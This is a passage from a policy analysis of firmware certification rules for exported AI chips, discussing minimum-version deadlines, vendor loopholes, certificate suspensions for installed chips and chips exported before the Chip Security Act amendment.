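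Such an owner would probably ask for more time. An isolated network or a long computing job can justify a delay, but an owner can also use either as an excuse. The regulator could grant extensions only to owners who accept an inspection, which could expose a smuggler with little inconvenience to honest owners.

The vendor could also exploit the rule by replacing each release before its certification deadline. If it had 180 days to certify each release but issued a new one every 90 days, it would never have to certify anything. FedRAMP's six-month deadline for major versions allows a similar tactic. It would be better to limit the age of the newest *certified* version. If releases come every T days, certification takes L days and the vendor submits every release, that version will be at most T + L days old.

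If a vendor released firmware every 90 days and certification took 60 days, the newest certified version would never be more than 150 days old, so a 180-day limit on its age would be realistic. If certification took 270 days, the newest certified version could be up to 360 days old, or 540 if the vendor had to wait for one certificate before submitting the next version. The regulator would then have to choose a looser limit or find a faster scheme. A vendor that exceeded the limit could lose permission to export more chips of that model until it had a recent enough version certified.

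The most serious objection is that the law would force owners to install code that no laboratory had certified. A bad patch could crash chips or create a new weakness across the whole fleet, and foreign customers might suspect that a compulsory update from an American company served American intelligence agencies. A short independent review before release would help address both concerns. The regulator should also be able to pause the deadline if early users report serious faults.

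The minimum-version rule still seems best for governance features. An agency can be trusted to choose when to patch its own systems, but a chip owner may benefit from the flaw, so the regulator has to set the deadline.

### Chips already installed when a certificate is suspended

Under an exact-version rule, suspending a certificate could stop every chip of that model at once, including those in hospitals and universities, if the law required a certificate in good standing and a licence server enforced this automatically. Certification bodies might therefore hesitate to suspend a certificate even when buyers needed the warning. If the law required only a valid certificate, a suspension under the EUCC would not affect installed chips, because a suspended certificate remains valid.

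A better rule would treat new and installed chips differently. NIST makes a similar distinction for historical modules, which agencies may keep using in existing systems but may not choose for new ones. For AI chips, a suspension could immediately stop new exports of the affected model while letting owners keep using installed chips under temporary conditions, such as more frequent location checks or an early inspection.

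Under a patch-process rule, the law should let the vendor keep releasing urgent fixes during a suspension, because that is when customers most need them. Under a minimum-version rule, owners would already have a duty to install the fix once it was ready. The regulator would only have to set the new minimum version and the date, and could end the temporary conditions for each owner who had updated.

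Some flaws cannot be patched, and the eIDAS approach would end the certification of a chip that has one. Losing certification removes most of a signature device's legal value, but an uncertified AI chip can still train models, so the regulator would need another way to verify where it is. The June version of the Chip Security Act offers one by letting Commerce accept on-site audits instead of location checks. Estonia similarly kept its cards valid as physical identification when it suspended their digital functions.

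Chips exported before the law took effect might escape these rules. The June amendment applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it within or between foreign countries, and it does not clearly cover one that stays where it is. Commerce could bring many of those chips under the rules by making their owners' next purchase conditional on monitoring the chips they already have.
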